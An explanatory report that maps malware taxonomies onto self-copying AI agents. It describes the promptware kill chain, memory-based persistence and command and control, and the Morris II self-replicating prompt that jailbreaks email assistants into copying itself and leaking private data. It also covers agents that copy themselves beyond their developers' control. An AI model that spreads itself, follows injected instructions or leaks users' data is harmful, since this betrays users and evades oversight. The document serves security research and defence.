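# Malware taxonomies (propagation, persistence, control, payload) as a template for the risk from self-copying AI agents

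## Worms, botnets and AI agents

Malware is software that attackers put on other people's computers to steal from them, damage them or take them over. Some malware copies itself from machine to machine, and security researchers usually describe that kind as a set of separate mechanisms. Propagation is how it spreads, and persistence is how it stays in place through restarts and clean-up. Many such programs also have a command-and-control channel, through which somebody sends them orders. The payload is the code that serves the attacker's purpose rather than spreading the program.

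AI agents are language models that ordinary software runs in a loop, with tools, so that they can act over many steps toward a goal. Researchers have recently built some that can copy themselves onto other machines, and several groups now describe such agents, and the attacks on them, in terms of propagation, persistence, control and payload, the categories used for malware. This taxonomy comes from studying programs that follow their programmers' instructions exactly. An agent works out at least some of its steps for itself, so it is not obvious how much of the taxonomy applies to agents.

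### Viruses, worms and botnets

A virus copies itself by inserting its code into an existing program or document. When somebody runs or opens that file, the virus runs too and can infect more files. A worm needs no such host. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a worm as a self-contained program that replicates itself and usually runs without any help from the user. Some worms break in through a flaw in a network service, a program that waits for connections from other machines. Others send copies of themselves by email. John Shoch and Jon Hupp named worms at Xerox PARC in 1979, after a "tapeworm" that lives in the computer network in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Worms became widely known in 1988, when the Morris worm spread across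 the early Internet.

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) start by distinguishing worms from viruses. A virus infects files that would otherwise stay where they are, so it needs some user action to spread and tends to spread more slowly. They then concede that the line is not very sharp. A program could spread by hiding in the ordinary traffic that users generate, without anyone activating it and without searching for victims. By their first definition it might be a virus, but they loosen the definition and call it a worm.

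InformIT's textbook chapter *Strategies of Computer Worms* treats all worms as a subclass of viruses, but acknowledges that even members of the Computer Antivirus Researchers Organization disagree on what counts as a worm. Its examples show how the two categories overlap. Melissa spread by email in 1999 and infected Word documents just as a virus would. Nimda, in 2001, infected program files and also exploited vulnerabilities to start itself on new machines. For questions about AI agents, it is enough to define a worm loosely as a program that spreads itself from machine to machine over a network.

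The word "botnet" describes how machines are controlled, not how the malware spreads. A bot is a program that waits on a compromised machine for commands to attack other machines, and a botnet is a collection of such machines run by the same operator. Souppaya and Scarfone class bots among "attacker tools", which cannot infect anything on their own, so something else has to deliver them. This can be a worm, and Weaver and colleagues mention worms that attackers used to install remote-control programs on infected machines. But a botnet can also grow without worms, through websites that install bots on visitors' machines. Since a worm can also spread without an operator, a piece of malware may be a worm, a bot or both.

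Labels such as "virus" and "worm" have lost much of their practical value. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that many, perhaps most, instances of malware combine several methods, and that incident responders now follow largely the same procedure for every category. They advise organisations not to spend much time classifying each incident. It still helps to ask how a program finds its next machine or where it gets its commands, and those questions have answers even when people disagree about whether it is a virus or a worm.

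### What an AI agent consists of

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic (2026) told NIST so in March, adding that this was in some ways a healthy sign because developers are still trying out many different designs. In January, NIST (2026) had described agent systems by their parts: at least one generative model, plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its behaviour: it makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Describing agents by their parts is more useful for a comparison with malware, and five parts matter: weights, scaffold, tools, credentials and computing power.

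The weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns input text into output text. They are stored as files, which do nothing until a computer loads and runs them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the weights of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, take up about 119 gigabytes. By contrast, Slammer, one of the worms that Weaver and colleagues discuss, travelled in a single network packet. Qwen3.5-122B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the files. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers, and customers reach the model only through an interface that receives and returns text.

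The scaffold, which some writers call the harness, is ordinary code. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes it as the code that structures an agent's inputs and outputs and handles its interactions with the user and with tools. Typically, the scaffold builds a text (the prompt) from standing instructions, the user's request and any other information the model needs, then sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a command, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or something fails. Many scaffolds also save notes and add them to the prompt in later sessions, which gives the agent a kind of memory.

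A tool is anything the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a command line, a web browser or a mailbox. Tools alone are of limited use to an agent, because most things worth doing on a computer require permission. Credentials, which are passwords, keys and access tokens, provide that permission by letting a tool act on an account or log in to a server. An agent that manages its owner's email has, in effect, its owner's right to send email.

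Running a sizeable language model takes graphics processors (GPUs) with a lot of memory. Air and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end GPUs, which rent for five to eight dollars an hour, and that smaller models can run on one. A traditional worm, by contrast, is light enough to run on almost any machine it can break into. To make a full working copy of itself elsewhere, an agent must find a machine with suitable hardware, which few Internet-facing servers have so far.

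Language models receive both instructions and data as text, and they cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the data they should only process. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing hostile instructions in text that a model will read. The attacker can type the instructions to the model (direct injection) or plant them in a web page, email or document that someone else's model later retrieves (indirect injection).

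*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits Simon Willison with coining the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles database commands into a website's input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the analogy a bad one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. It advises designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to assume that an attacker who gets through can do the worst that the model's tools allow. An attacker can therefore do more harm through an agent that can send email and run commands than through a chatbot with no tools, which can only give bad answers.

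### What it can mean for an agent to copy itself

There is little doubt that a copy of a worm is the program working on another machine. An AI agent has several parts, though, and people use the term "self-replication" even when the parts being copied are quite different.

In the strictest sense of self-copying, the agent's model weights move to the new machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent's deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, and it counts the model weights, application code and runtime environment as parts of the replica. Air and colleagues use a similar list of prompts, weights and harness. Once the transfer is over, such a copy depends on nobody, since it runs on the new machine's own processors. An agent whose model sits behind a provider's interface has no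 access to its own weights, so it cannot copy itself in this sense unless it first steals them from the company that holds them. It could instead install a different, open-weight model on the new machine and pass on its instructions. Whether the result would be a copy or a different agent depends on how one defines the agent, and the difference may not matter much to a defender.

An agent can launch another instance of itself far more easily than it can copy its weights. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes self-replication as an agent creating additional instances of itself in response to pressure from its environment or the needs of its task. This definition includes an agent whose weights never move. Such an agent can put its scaffold and an access key on a second machine, and both programs then use the same model through the same provider. This takes only a few files and a working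 account, but the provider can watch the traffic and cancel the key. Agents also routinely do something similar with their users' permission when they hand part of a job to a sub-agent, so an extra instance is not alarming in itself. One would want to know who authorised it, who pays for it and whether anyone can switch it off.

The smallest thing an agent can pass on is a prompt. A self-replicating prompt is text that makes a language model perform some action and reproduce the text where another model will read it. For example, an email assistant might read a message with hidden instructions to forward private data and to include the same instructions in every reply. The recipients' assistants then read those replies, and the process repeats. No weights or software are copied, because the prompt uses the agent each victim already has, including its model, scaffold, credentials and computing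 power. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes the result as a worm-like cascade. In older malware terms, it is arguably closer to a virus, particularly the macro viruses that live in documents and run inside an application such as Word. Air and colleagues treat it as a different threat model from models that copy themselves, which seems right because the attacker's text is what replicates, and the agents are its hosts.

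A claim that "AI can now self-replicate" could therefore refer to a 119-gigabyte transfer to a hijacked server, a second process on a paid account, or a paragraph in an email. Each calls for a different defence. The server's owner can act in the first case, the model's provider in the second, and the email assistant's developer in the third.

### Familiar parts, and four views of them

Weaver and colleagues sort worms by how they find targets, how they move, how they start running, what payload they carry and who might release them. Work on AI agents has begun to use similar categories. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks on applications that use language models into seven stages, including persistence and command and control, terms already used for malware. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks the injected text into components and maps these onto the same seven stages. *Autonomous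 LLM Agent Worms* describes propagation through "persistent carriers", which are files that an agent will read again later.

Air and colleagues add a distinction between capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, and propensity, whether it tries. Malware researchers had little use for this distinction because a worm like Slammer was written to spread. The computer scientist David Lie says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* that worms before AI could only follow certain instructions from their designer.

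So the question is whether a scheme that researchers worked out for programs with fixed instructions also describes agents that can copy themselves, and if it does so only in part, where it fails. Four views are in circulation:

- Attacks on AI agents have the same parts as malware, with prompts doing much of the work that code used to do.
- A language model is one more module inside ordinary malware, which sends it requests while running and uses the answers.
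- In an AI-driven worm, such as the one that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built at Toronto, the model plans the spread, but a human being still wrote the program and decided to release it.
- A goal-directed agent, one that picks its actions by what they contribute to a goal, merges the parts, because copying itself, staying in operation and acquiring resources all become means to the same end.

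These four views address different questions. The second could be entirely correct about a criminal's program that uses a language model to generate a bit of code, while the fourth is correct about an agent that has escaped its developer's control. Air and colleagues similarly distinguish the deliberate release of AI worms by people from replication by agents acting on their own initiative. They think autonomous replication faces extra barriers, including the need to obtain the model's weights.

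The views conflict on four points when their holders generalise: who or what determines the damage, where the drive to spread comes from, whether researchers find some of the capabilities without the others when they test them, and whether removing one part still stops the whole.

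## How malware taxonomies separate spreading, persistence, control and damage

Researchers have divided worms into parts in different ways, depending on their purpose. Some wanted to work out which defences would stop which worms, some were describing how programmers build worms, and others needed a shared vocabulary for reporting break-ins. But all their lists separate the code that spreads a worm from the code that uses the machines it reaches. People who apply malware terms to AI agents are mainly borrowing that separation.

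### The 2003 taxonomy

Weaver and colleagues' five factors are target discovery, carrier (how the worm's code gets to a machine), activation (how it starts running there), payload and attacker. For each factor, they list the known options and some that nobody had yet seen in use.

The simplest way for a worm to find targets is scanning, which means trying network addresses in sequence or at random. Small differences in the scanning code can greatly affect how fast a worm spreads. Code Red I, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, infected about 360,000 machines and took roughly twelve hours to saturate the vulnerable population. The delay in setting up each connection slowed its scanner. Weaver and colleagues estimate that a scanner limited only by bandwidth could have done the same in under fifteen minutes.

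A worm can also find victims without scanning. The attacker can prepare a list of victims in advance, or write the worm to fetch one from a server that already keeps it, such as the matchmaking service of an online game. A "topological" worm looks for addresses on the machine it has just infected. The Morris worm did this in 1988, when the Internet was so sparse that scanning would have found very little. The speed of a topological worm depends on how many steps separate the first victim from the others, and in a well-connected application there may be only a few. Passive worms do not search for victims. Gnuman, for example, ran on a file-sharing network and answered every query with a copy of itself. Passive worms usually spread slowly, but they produce no unusual traffic for defenders to notice.

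Weaver and colleagues distinguish three ways a worm's code reaches a new machine. A self-carried worm sends its code as part of the attack. A second-channel worm transfers code over a separate connection. Blaster's attack, for example, only gave it access, and the victim's machine then connected back to download the rest. An embedded worm travels inside ordinary traffic, by adding to normal messages or replacing them. If all copies come from one site, defenders can stop the distribution by taking that site down, but this doesn't work if every infected machine passes on its own copy.

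How a worm is activated strongly affects how fast it spreads. The slowest worms need a person to run them, so their creators rely on persuasion. Melissa arrived as an important message from an acquaintance, and ILOVEYOU appealed to the recipient's vanity. Other worms start when the user does something unrelated, such as logging in or restarting the machine, or when a scheduled process runs, such as an automatic updater. The fastest worms exploit flaws in services that are always on, so they start running as soon as they arrive.

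By far the most common case is a payload that is missing or does not work. Working payloads include remote control, spam relays, theft or destruction of data, and denial of service, which means flooding a website or network with traffic until it stops responding. Weaver and colleagues also consider payloads that reach beyond the Internet, such as using attached modems to tie up emergency telephone lines.

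Weaver and colleagues list attackers ranging from curious students to extortionists, political protesters, terrorists and states at war. The attacker is not part of the program, but they include the category because different people want different payloads, and because the easiest defence is sometimes to remove the motive for writing a worm. Of the five factors, this one most clearly assumes a human author.

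### Essential and optional components

In a 2005 chapter on InformIT, the antivirus researcher Peter Szor describes a worm as a set of modules. The two essential modules are a target locator and an infection propagator, which transfers the worm to a new machine and gains control there. The propagator therefore covers what Weaver and colleagues divide into carrier and activation. Remote control, an update interface, a life-cycle manager and payload routines are optional.

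A module is "nonessential" only in the sense that the program would still be a worm without it. Szor describes remote control as important, since without it the author cannot send orders to the copies. For many authors, the nonessential modules are the reason for writing a worm at all. The spammers who used the Bobax worm wanted machines that would relay their email, and the essential modules were their way of getting the relay code onto those machines.

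The life-cycle manager, perhaps the least familiar of these modules, limits how long a worm runs. Welchia, which its author released to find and remove the Blaster worm, shut itself down in early 2004. By then, one monitored network had recorded attacks from about 30,000 infected systems. Bugs in this module have kept other worms running indefinitely, and outsiders have sometimes patched worms so that they never stop.

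The categories in a worm taxonomy depend a good deal on its purpose. *The Future of Internet Worms* (Nazario, Anderson and colleagues, 2001) lists six components: reconnaissance, specific attacks, a command interface, communications, intelligence, and unused attack capabilities. "Intelligence" is the worm network's record of its own members. For Ramen, a Linux worm, this record was two email accounts to which each newly infected machine reported. The list has no category for the payload. One worm installed a program that used its victims' processors for a public code-breaking contest, and the paper puts that program in a catch-all category with the unused attacks. The paper treats a worm as a network of cooperating machines, so three of the six categories cover communication and control.

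Nazario and colleagues argue that their components are distinct, though they can appear to overlap, and that separate categories make it easier to think about new worms and new defences. For example, their command interface is tightly coupled to the communications channel, but an operator could reach the same interface through several different channels. That is a good reason to treat the two functions separately, even if a particular worm always uses them together.

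### Central and peer-to-peer control

Unlike a worm that nobody intends to direct, a botnet needs a control channel, and how its operator arranges that channel affects how easily defenders can break it.

In the simplest arrangement, all infected machines contact one place. Copies of PrettyPark joined a private chat channel, where they could receive commands to copy or delete files. Babylonia, which appeared in 1999, fetched its updates from a single website and could get no more once the authorities removed the site. Its author then joined a team that wrote the Hybris worm. As Szor describes it, Hybris could also collect updates from a public newsgroup. Infected machines posted the updates back to the newsgroup for others to find, so the worm's network kept receiving them after its first website was gone.

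In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders or files among themselves, so defenders have no central server to seize. In Slapper's network, for example, each new victim received the addresses of the machines already there, and news of its arrival spread to the others. A weakness of this design is that an attacker who starts several outbreaks may end up with several unconnected networks.

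Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in late 2008, moved from central control toward peer-to-peer control. Every copy calculated a new list of domain names to contact each day, instead of using a fixed address. The worm's creators could calculate the same list, so they only had to register a few of the names and wait for infected machines to connect. *Conficker Summary and Review*, by Piscitello (2010) of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, describes how security companies and domain registries responded by registering or blocking the names first. The creators then released a variant that chose from more than 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com), whereas the first variant had used five top-level domains. They also added a peer-to-peer network. According to SRI International, a research institute that analysed the worm, this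 variant used the domain names only if the peer-to-peer service had failed to start or had no file to share.

People other than a worm's owner may be able to use its control channel. Code Red II left a backdoor open to anyone with a web browser, and some of its opponents used it to switch off the vulnerable software on infected machines. Early versions of Mydoom accepted updates from anyone, so other worms spread through the machines it had taken over. Hybris and Conficker avoided this by running a new file only if it carried a digital signature that nobody but their creators could produce.

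### Persistence as a category of its own

None of these schemes has a heading for persistence. The five factors of Weaver and colleagues do not cover how a worm survives a restart or an attempt to remove it. The closest factor is activation, under which Weaver and colleagues mention worms that write themselves to another machine's disk and run when that machine next restarts. This explains how the worm first starts, but they do not discuss whether it will start again after every later restart.

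The omission probably made sense for fast-spreading worms. While thousands of infected machines are scanning the Internet, a machine that loses its copy of the worm in a restart can soon be reinfected, unless someone has fixed the flaw. The outbreak therefore continues even when individual copies are lost. An attacker who wants to stay inside one particular company cannot rely on reinfection.

ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, is mainly concerned with intruders of that kind. MITRE, the US non-profit research organisation that maintains it, sorts these methods into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's reason for doing something, and a technique is a way of doing it. Persistence is one of fifteen tactics in the part of the catalogue on company networks, along with lateral movement (moving through the victim's environment), command and control, and impact. MITRE's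 *Persistence* defines the tactic as keeping access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. This is broader than surviving a reboot, because an intruder who sets up a second account in case someone changes the password on the first is practising persistence without leaving any malware behind.

ATT&CK has no tactic called "payload". Its Impact tactic covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data, while theft falls under Collection and Exfiltration. A spam relay, which Weaver and colleagues would call a payload, has no obvious place among the tactics, because sending spam neither steals from the infected machine nor damages it. The usual four-part division into propagation, persistence, control and payload is therefore something of a composite, with payload taken from the study of worms and persistence from the study of intrusions.

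MITRE also revises its categories sometimes. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) splits the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, because hiding from security software and breaking it are different aims. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) adds techniques that focus on or use AI, but the number of tactics stays at fifteen. So far, MITRE has fit AI into existing tactics. It still assumes an attacker with aims, since it defines every tactic by what "the adversary is trying to" do.

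### What independence meant in practice

Weaver and colleagues write in their conclusion that carrier, activation and payload "are independent of each other", meaning that a worm's designer can choose each one separately. A worm that starts itself through a flaw in a server could carry a spam relay, a program that erases the disk, or no payload at all, so knowing how it starts does not tell you what it carries. The parts still depend on each other when the worm runs, because a payload cannot do anything on a machine that the worm has failed to reach.

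A worm's payload depends on its propagation code, but not the reverse. A bug in the propagation code usually stops the worm from spreading, whereas a worm with a broken payload can still spread. This fits Szor's division between essential and nonessential modules.

Because the parts were independent, attackers could build and test them separately. Much of the code for scanning and moving files works with any exploit, so an attacker can finish it before anyone has found a flaw to use it on. The attacker can also test destructive code on a single computer at home. Weaver and colleagues think one of the ineffective worms already in circulation may have been a test of the distribution code alone. Once a suitable flaw becomes public, the attacker only has to add the exploit. Slapper's writer did this by inserting a new exploit into the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper. Weaver and colleagues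 infer that the gap between the announcement of a flaw and the release of a worm could shrink almost to nothing.

They think this works better for some worms than for others. A worm that finds victims through an application's address lists, or by querying a game's matchmaking server, needs code written for that application or game. Ready-made kits for email worms existed only because so many people used the same few email programs.

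Rivalry between worm authors produced further evidence that the parts are separable. Szor describes a worm called Gaobot.AJS that modified copies of another worm, Sasser, on machines that had both. The modified copies still found and broke into new machines, but those machines then downloaded Gaobot. Sasser's spreading code could deliver a completely different worm, which its author had obviously not planned for, so the code did not depend much on what it carried.

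Defenders also benefited because spreading was independent of payload. Scanning looks very different from normal traffic, so a device that restricts suspicious bursts of new connections can hold back a whole family of worms, including new ones, even if its designers know nothing about the payloads. But Weaver and colleagues warn that some of the most successful worms used several methods of spreading at once. Nimda was one of these, so a defence that blocked only one of its methods would have left the others open.

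### Code Red I, Slammer and Conficker

The table below breaks down three worms by function. The Conficker column combines several variants of the worm. It draws on MITRE's ATT&CK entry, *Conficker* (2021), and on two studies by researchers at SRI International. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran) examines variants A and B, and *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) examines the variant that followed.

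| Function | Code Red I | Slammer | Conficker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | Scanning, slowed by the wait for each connection | Scanning, limited only by bandwidth | Scanning; from variant B, also shared folders and removable drives |
| Carrier | Self-carried | Self-carried, in a single packet | Second channel: the victim downloads the worm from the machine that attacked it; from variant B, also copies placed on shared folders and drives |
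| Activation | Starts itself through a flaw in a web server | Starts itself through a flaw in a network service | Starts itself through a flaw in Windows; on removable drives, a misleading menu entry tricks the user into starting it |
| Persistence | No category in the 2003 taxonomy | No category in the 2003 taxonomy | Runs at every start-up, disables security software, deletes the restore points that could undo the infection |
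| Command and control | None listed; the backdoor came with Code Red II | None | Daily lists of domain names; later also a peer-to-peer network |
| Payload | Denial-of-service attack | None | Variant A tried to download fake antivirus software; all variants run any program that the authors have signed |

Code Red I and Slammer spread in very similar ways, but only Code Red I carries a payload, as one would expect if the payload is independent of the other categories. Slammer's traffic alone caused serious disruption, even though its payload cell is empty. The persistence row has blanks because the taxonomy has no category for persistence, so the blanks are not evidence about the worms. A researcher in 2003 could have filled in every category for Slammer without finding out whether it survived a restart.

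Conficker fits these categories less neatly. Porras and colleagues counted about 4.7 million Internet addresses affected by variant A and 6.7 million by variant B, though they estimated that fewer than one million and three million machines, respectively, were active at one time. They could not at first say what the worm was for. After studying variant C, they concluded that its main purpose was to give its authors a secure way of delivering programs to millions of computers. They describe the update service that did this as essentially a replacement for classic command and control. On that reading, the control channel is also most of the payload, because the worm's authors could use it to deliver whatever harmful program they later chose.

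The effort to contain Conficker shows that defenders could disrupt one of its functions without removing the others. Piscitello reports that the campaign against its domain names disrupted the worm authors' communications and forced them to change the worm, but did not eradicate the infection or dismantle the botnet. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in 2016, when Conficker turned up on computers at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany. CyOTE (2025), a US government programme on attacks against industrial systems, notes that the plant's internal network was isolated from the Internet, which hindered the worm from spreading to outside machines and kept outsiders from reaching the infected ones. The worm was still on the plant's computers, and MITRE records that the plant shut down temporarily while staff scanned its systems.

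### Where one part depends on another

Weaver and colleagues leave target discovery out of their independence claim, and their discussion of embedded carriers suggests why. An embedded worm hides in ordinary traffic, which is only useful if the worm also finds its victims discreetly. A programmer could build a worm that scanned much of the Internet and then hid its code in someone's normal messages, but hiding the code would achieve little because the scanning would already have given the worm away.

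Slammer connects finding addresses and delivering code in a different way. The whole worm fitted in one packet, so it could send itself without first setting up a connection, which made its scanning extremely fast. Weaver and colleagues regard the speed as an accident of the design. Szor adds that Slammer appears to find an address and send the worm there in a single function call, but he still counts these as two features because they are different jobs, even if one piece of code does both. The distinction is useful for understanding the worm, but it would not help anyone delete one function and leave the other.

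Updates are harder to classify. Weaver and colleagues treat them as a type of payload, which they call "worm maintenance". But they define the payload as code separate from the propagation routines, and they note that an update could add new exploits and so increase the worm's spread. Babylonia's website, for example, offered four modules. One could reinstall the worm on a cleaned machine, another infected more machines through a chat program, a third reported infections so that the worm's author could count them, and the fourth displayed a message every January. All four arrived in the same way, but only the message is a payload in the ordinary sense. The others belong under persistence, propagation and what Szor calls self-tracking.

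Szor groups the update interface with remote control, which seems the better place for it. Updates are still not independent of the other parts, because anyone who controls them can replace everything else. Hybris had about twenty known modules, including ones that infected new types of file, attacked antivirus programs, launched denial-of-service attacks and drew a spiral on the screen. A table like the one above would have gone out of date when its creators posted the next module.

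In Conficker C, the spreading mechanism also serves as a means of control. The worm repairs the flaw through which it entered. The repair keeps out other attackers but still admits code from Conficker's authors and from other infected machines. Porras and colleagues therefore list renewed exploitation of the flaw among the worm's update services. Piscitello describes how an infected machine that came under attack checked whether the incoming code matched its own. If it did, the machine treated the attacker as another member of the network and connected back to share files, so a failed attempt to spread became a way to set up the control channel.

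A payload can also help malware persist. Weaver and colleagues describe a "coercive payload" that does no damage unless someone disturbs the worm. A user who tries to remove it risks losing everything on the machine. They class it as a payload because the worm carries code for doing harm, but the threat is meant to keep the worm in place. In ATT&CK's terms, the code would have an impact only if its persistence had failed.

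Finally, propagation can depend on control. Szor mentions variants of a worm called Tendoolf that spread only when the operator sent a signal over a chat channel, which he says often confuses junior researchers. Cutting off the channel would stop these variants from spreading, but it would have made no difference to Slammer. An analyst can find out whether a worm waits for a signal by reading its code. In 2001, Nazario and colleagues observed that most worms at the time were monolithic, meaning that each copy was identical to its parent, so what an analyst learned from one copy applied to all of them.

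## The view that attacks on AI agents have the same parts as malware

The simplest view is that malware taxonomies carry over to AI agents almost unchanged. A malicious program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out against its owner's interests. A language model also carries out instructions, and an attacker can write them in plain English. If malicious instructions reach an agent that has a mailbox and a command line, they can do much of what a malicious program could do with the same access. The attacker still has to get in, stay in, spread and use the access for something, and defenders can try to stop each step separately.

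Brodt and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They define "promptware" as text, images or audio engineered to act as malware when a language model processes it. The definition excludes ordinary software flaws in applications that contain a language model, because prompts don't trigger them. They think prompt injection resembles script injection, in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's application and can sometimes take over the machine, more than it resembles SQL injection. They think the usual comparison with SQL injection makes prompt injection sound too harmless, because SQL injection mostly affects one database.

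### The seven stages of promptware

In a paper posted in January 2026 and revised in February, Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages. They call the sequence a kill chain, a security term for the steps from an attacker's first move to their final goal. The last column of the table below shows how many of the 36 attacks they reviewed include each stage, according to their case-by-case list.

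| Stage | In an attack on a language model application | Counterpart in malware | Attacks with this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's prompt | Breaking in through a flaw or a deceived user | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do things it would normally refuse | Moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which tools and data it can reach | Studying the target, usually before breaking in | 1 |
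| Persistence | The text stays in a mailbox, a document store or the assistant's memory | Surviving restarts and clean-up | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | A remote-control channel | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | Moving through a network | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Data theft, fraud, running code, controlling devices | Payload | 36 |

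The idea of persistence applies well to AI agents. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In the first, hostile text in an email or shared document does nothing until the application retrieves that item for a later task, so the attack depends on the item seeming relevant. In the second, the text is in an assistant's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", and becomes part of every later conversation. This second form resembles an infected start-up file on an ordinary computer, which runs every time the computer starts, whatever the user is doing.

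Command and control also has an equivalent, though it is rare because it needs both persistence and an application that fetches material from the Internet. In an October 2024 demonstration called ChatGPT ZombAI, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check a page on GitHub, a code-hosting site, for new commands. In January 2026, the Reprompt attack made Microsoft Copilot repeatedly fetch new prompts from the attacker's server. Several other attacks used a prompt only to run code that installed a conventional remote-control program, so their later stages were themselves malware.

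The comparison is looser for privilege escalation. In an article for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues liken jailbreaking to an intruder's move from a standard account to an administrator's. They acknowledge in their paper, though, that a language model has no such accounts, and that "privilege" here refers to which of its existing abilities the model will use. A jailbroken email assistant still cannot open a mailbox it has no password for. An attacker also doesn't need to jailbreak a model to make it do something it would do for anyone, such as send a message.

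Brodt and colleagues call the kill chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They note that attackers may skip stages, merge them or run several at once, and that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp. Reconnaissance also comes later than in conventional attacks, where the attacker usually studies the target before breaking in. With promptware, it follows entry and jailbreaking, and the model examines its own surroundings on the attacker's behalf. Attackers who write a prompt for one particular application can skip this stage, which may be why only one of the 36 attacks includes it.

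### The review of 36 studies and incidents

The 36 cases date from February 2023 to January 2026. Brodt and colleagues say in their abstract that at least 21 of them cover four or more stages, but in their introduction they say at least 15. The body of the paper supports 22. Thirteen attacks cover four stages, nine cover five, and none cover six or seven. Adding up the entries in the case-by-case list gives the same totals. Fifteen is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

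Brodt and colleagues see a clear trend toward longer attacks. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since. The numbers are small, and they chose the cases for their prominence. Many of the cases are also demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to show something more elaborate than the last demonstration, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals are doing.

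Nearly every attack has an entry, a jailbreak and a harmful result, so a four-stage attack usually adds only one other stage. That stage is persistence in nine of the thirteen four-stage attacks and lateral movement in the other four.

Lateral movement is also a broader category than worm propagation. In "Invitation Is All You Need", for example, researchers hid a prompt in a calendar invitation's title. When the victim asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the victim. Brodt and colleagues count the step from the assistant to Zoom as lateral movement, although nothing copied itself and everything happened on the victim's own devices. By their labels, only four of the eleven attacks with lateral movement spread by self-copying. The review is therefore good evidence that attacks on language models now have several distinct steps, but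 only a few of its cases bear on self-copying.

### Morris II

The earliest of those few is Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested it on email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation. Such an assistant stores its user's emails in a database. When the user wants a draft, the assistant looks up the stored emails that most resemble the task and adds them to the model's prompt.

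The attacker sends one email containing a self-replicating prompt, and the recipient's assistant stores it. Later, the user asks for help writing to someone else, and the software happens to retrieve the hostile email. The model then copies the prompt into the draft, along with private details from the other emails it has been shown. Once the user sends the message, the next recipient's assistant stores it and the cycle can repeat.

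Cohen and colleagues define a self-replicating prompt by what the model does with it:

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Here G is the model and ‖ joins text. The hostile part of the input consists of a jailbreak (j), an instruction to copy the text (r) and an instruction to do something harmful (m), with innocent text before and after it (pre and suf). The output contains j, r and m again, so it can serve as the input for another round. It also contains p₂, the product of the harmful instruction, such as a list of private details. Cohen and colleagues call p₂ the payload, though in a malware taxonomy the payload would be m.

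For their main tests, they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 100 emails from each of 20 employees in a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. With 20 emails in the prompt, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and theft succeeded about 20% of the time, or roughly one new infection for every five emails, both for replies and for drafts that the assistant was expanding. The attack worked less often when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone, because the subject lines had little in common with the hostile email, so the software seldom retrieved it.

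Whether the worm ran depended largely on the harmless text at the start of the email. In one test, the software retrieved the hostile email 77.1% of the time when it began with Wikipedia's paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time when it began with a generic greeting. The test conditions favored the attack, because the software retrieved 70% of the database. The opening text is separate from the jailbreak, the copying instruction and the payload, and would come under activation in the 2003 worm taxonomy.

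Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm through chains of 20 employees to see how well it survived repeated copying. They assumed that each assistant had retrieved the hostile text, and counted a copy as successful only if it reproduced that text exactly. The worm both copied itself and stole data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, its success rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the prompt. Success also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%.

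The payload was less reliable than the copying. When the model was asked to collect email addresses, 26% of those it returned did not appear in the emails it had read, and this rose to 37% when the prompt contained more emails. Often the model had made up a plausible address from someone's name. Conventional data-stealing programs do not normally invent data, though they may miss some.

Morris II has no command and control. The attacker does nothing after sending the first email. The stolen details never reach the attacker, because the prompt affects what the model writes but not whom the user sends it to. The attacker can still embarrass people by exposing their private information to their own correspondents. The harmful text is visible in the draft, so an attentive user could delete it.

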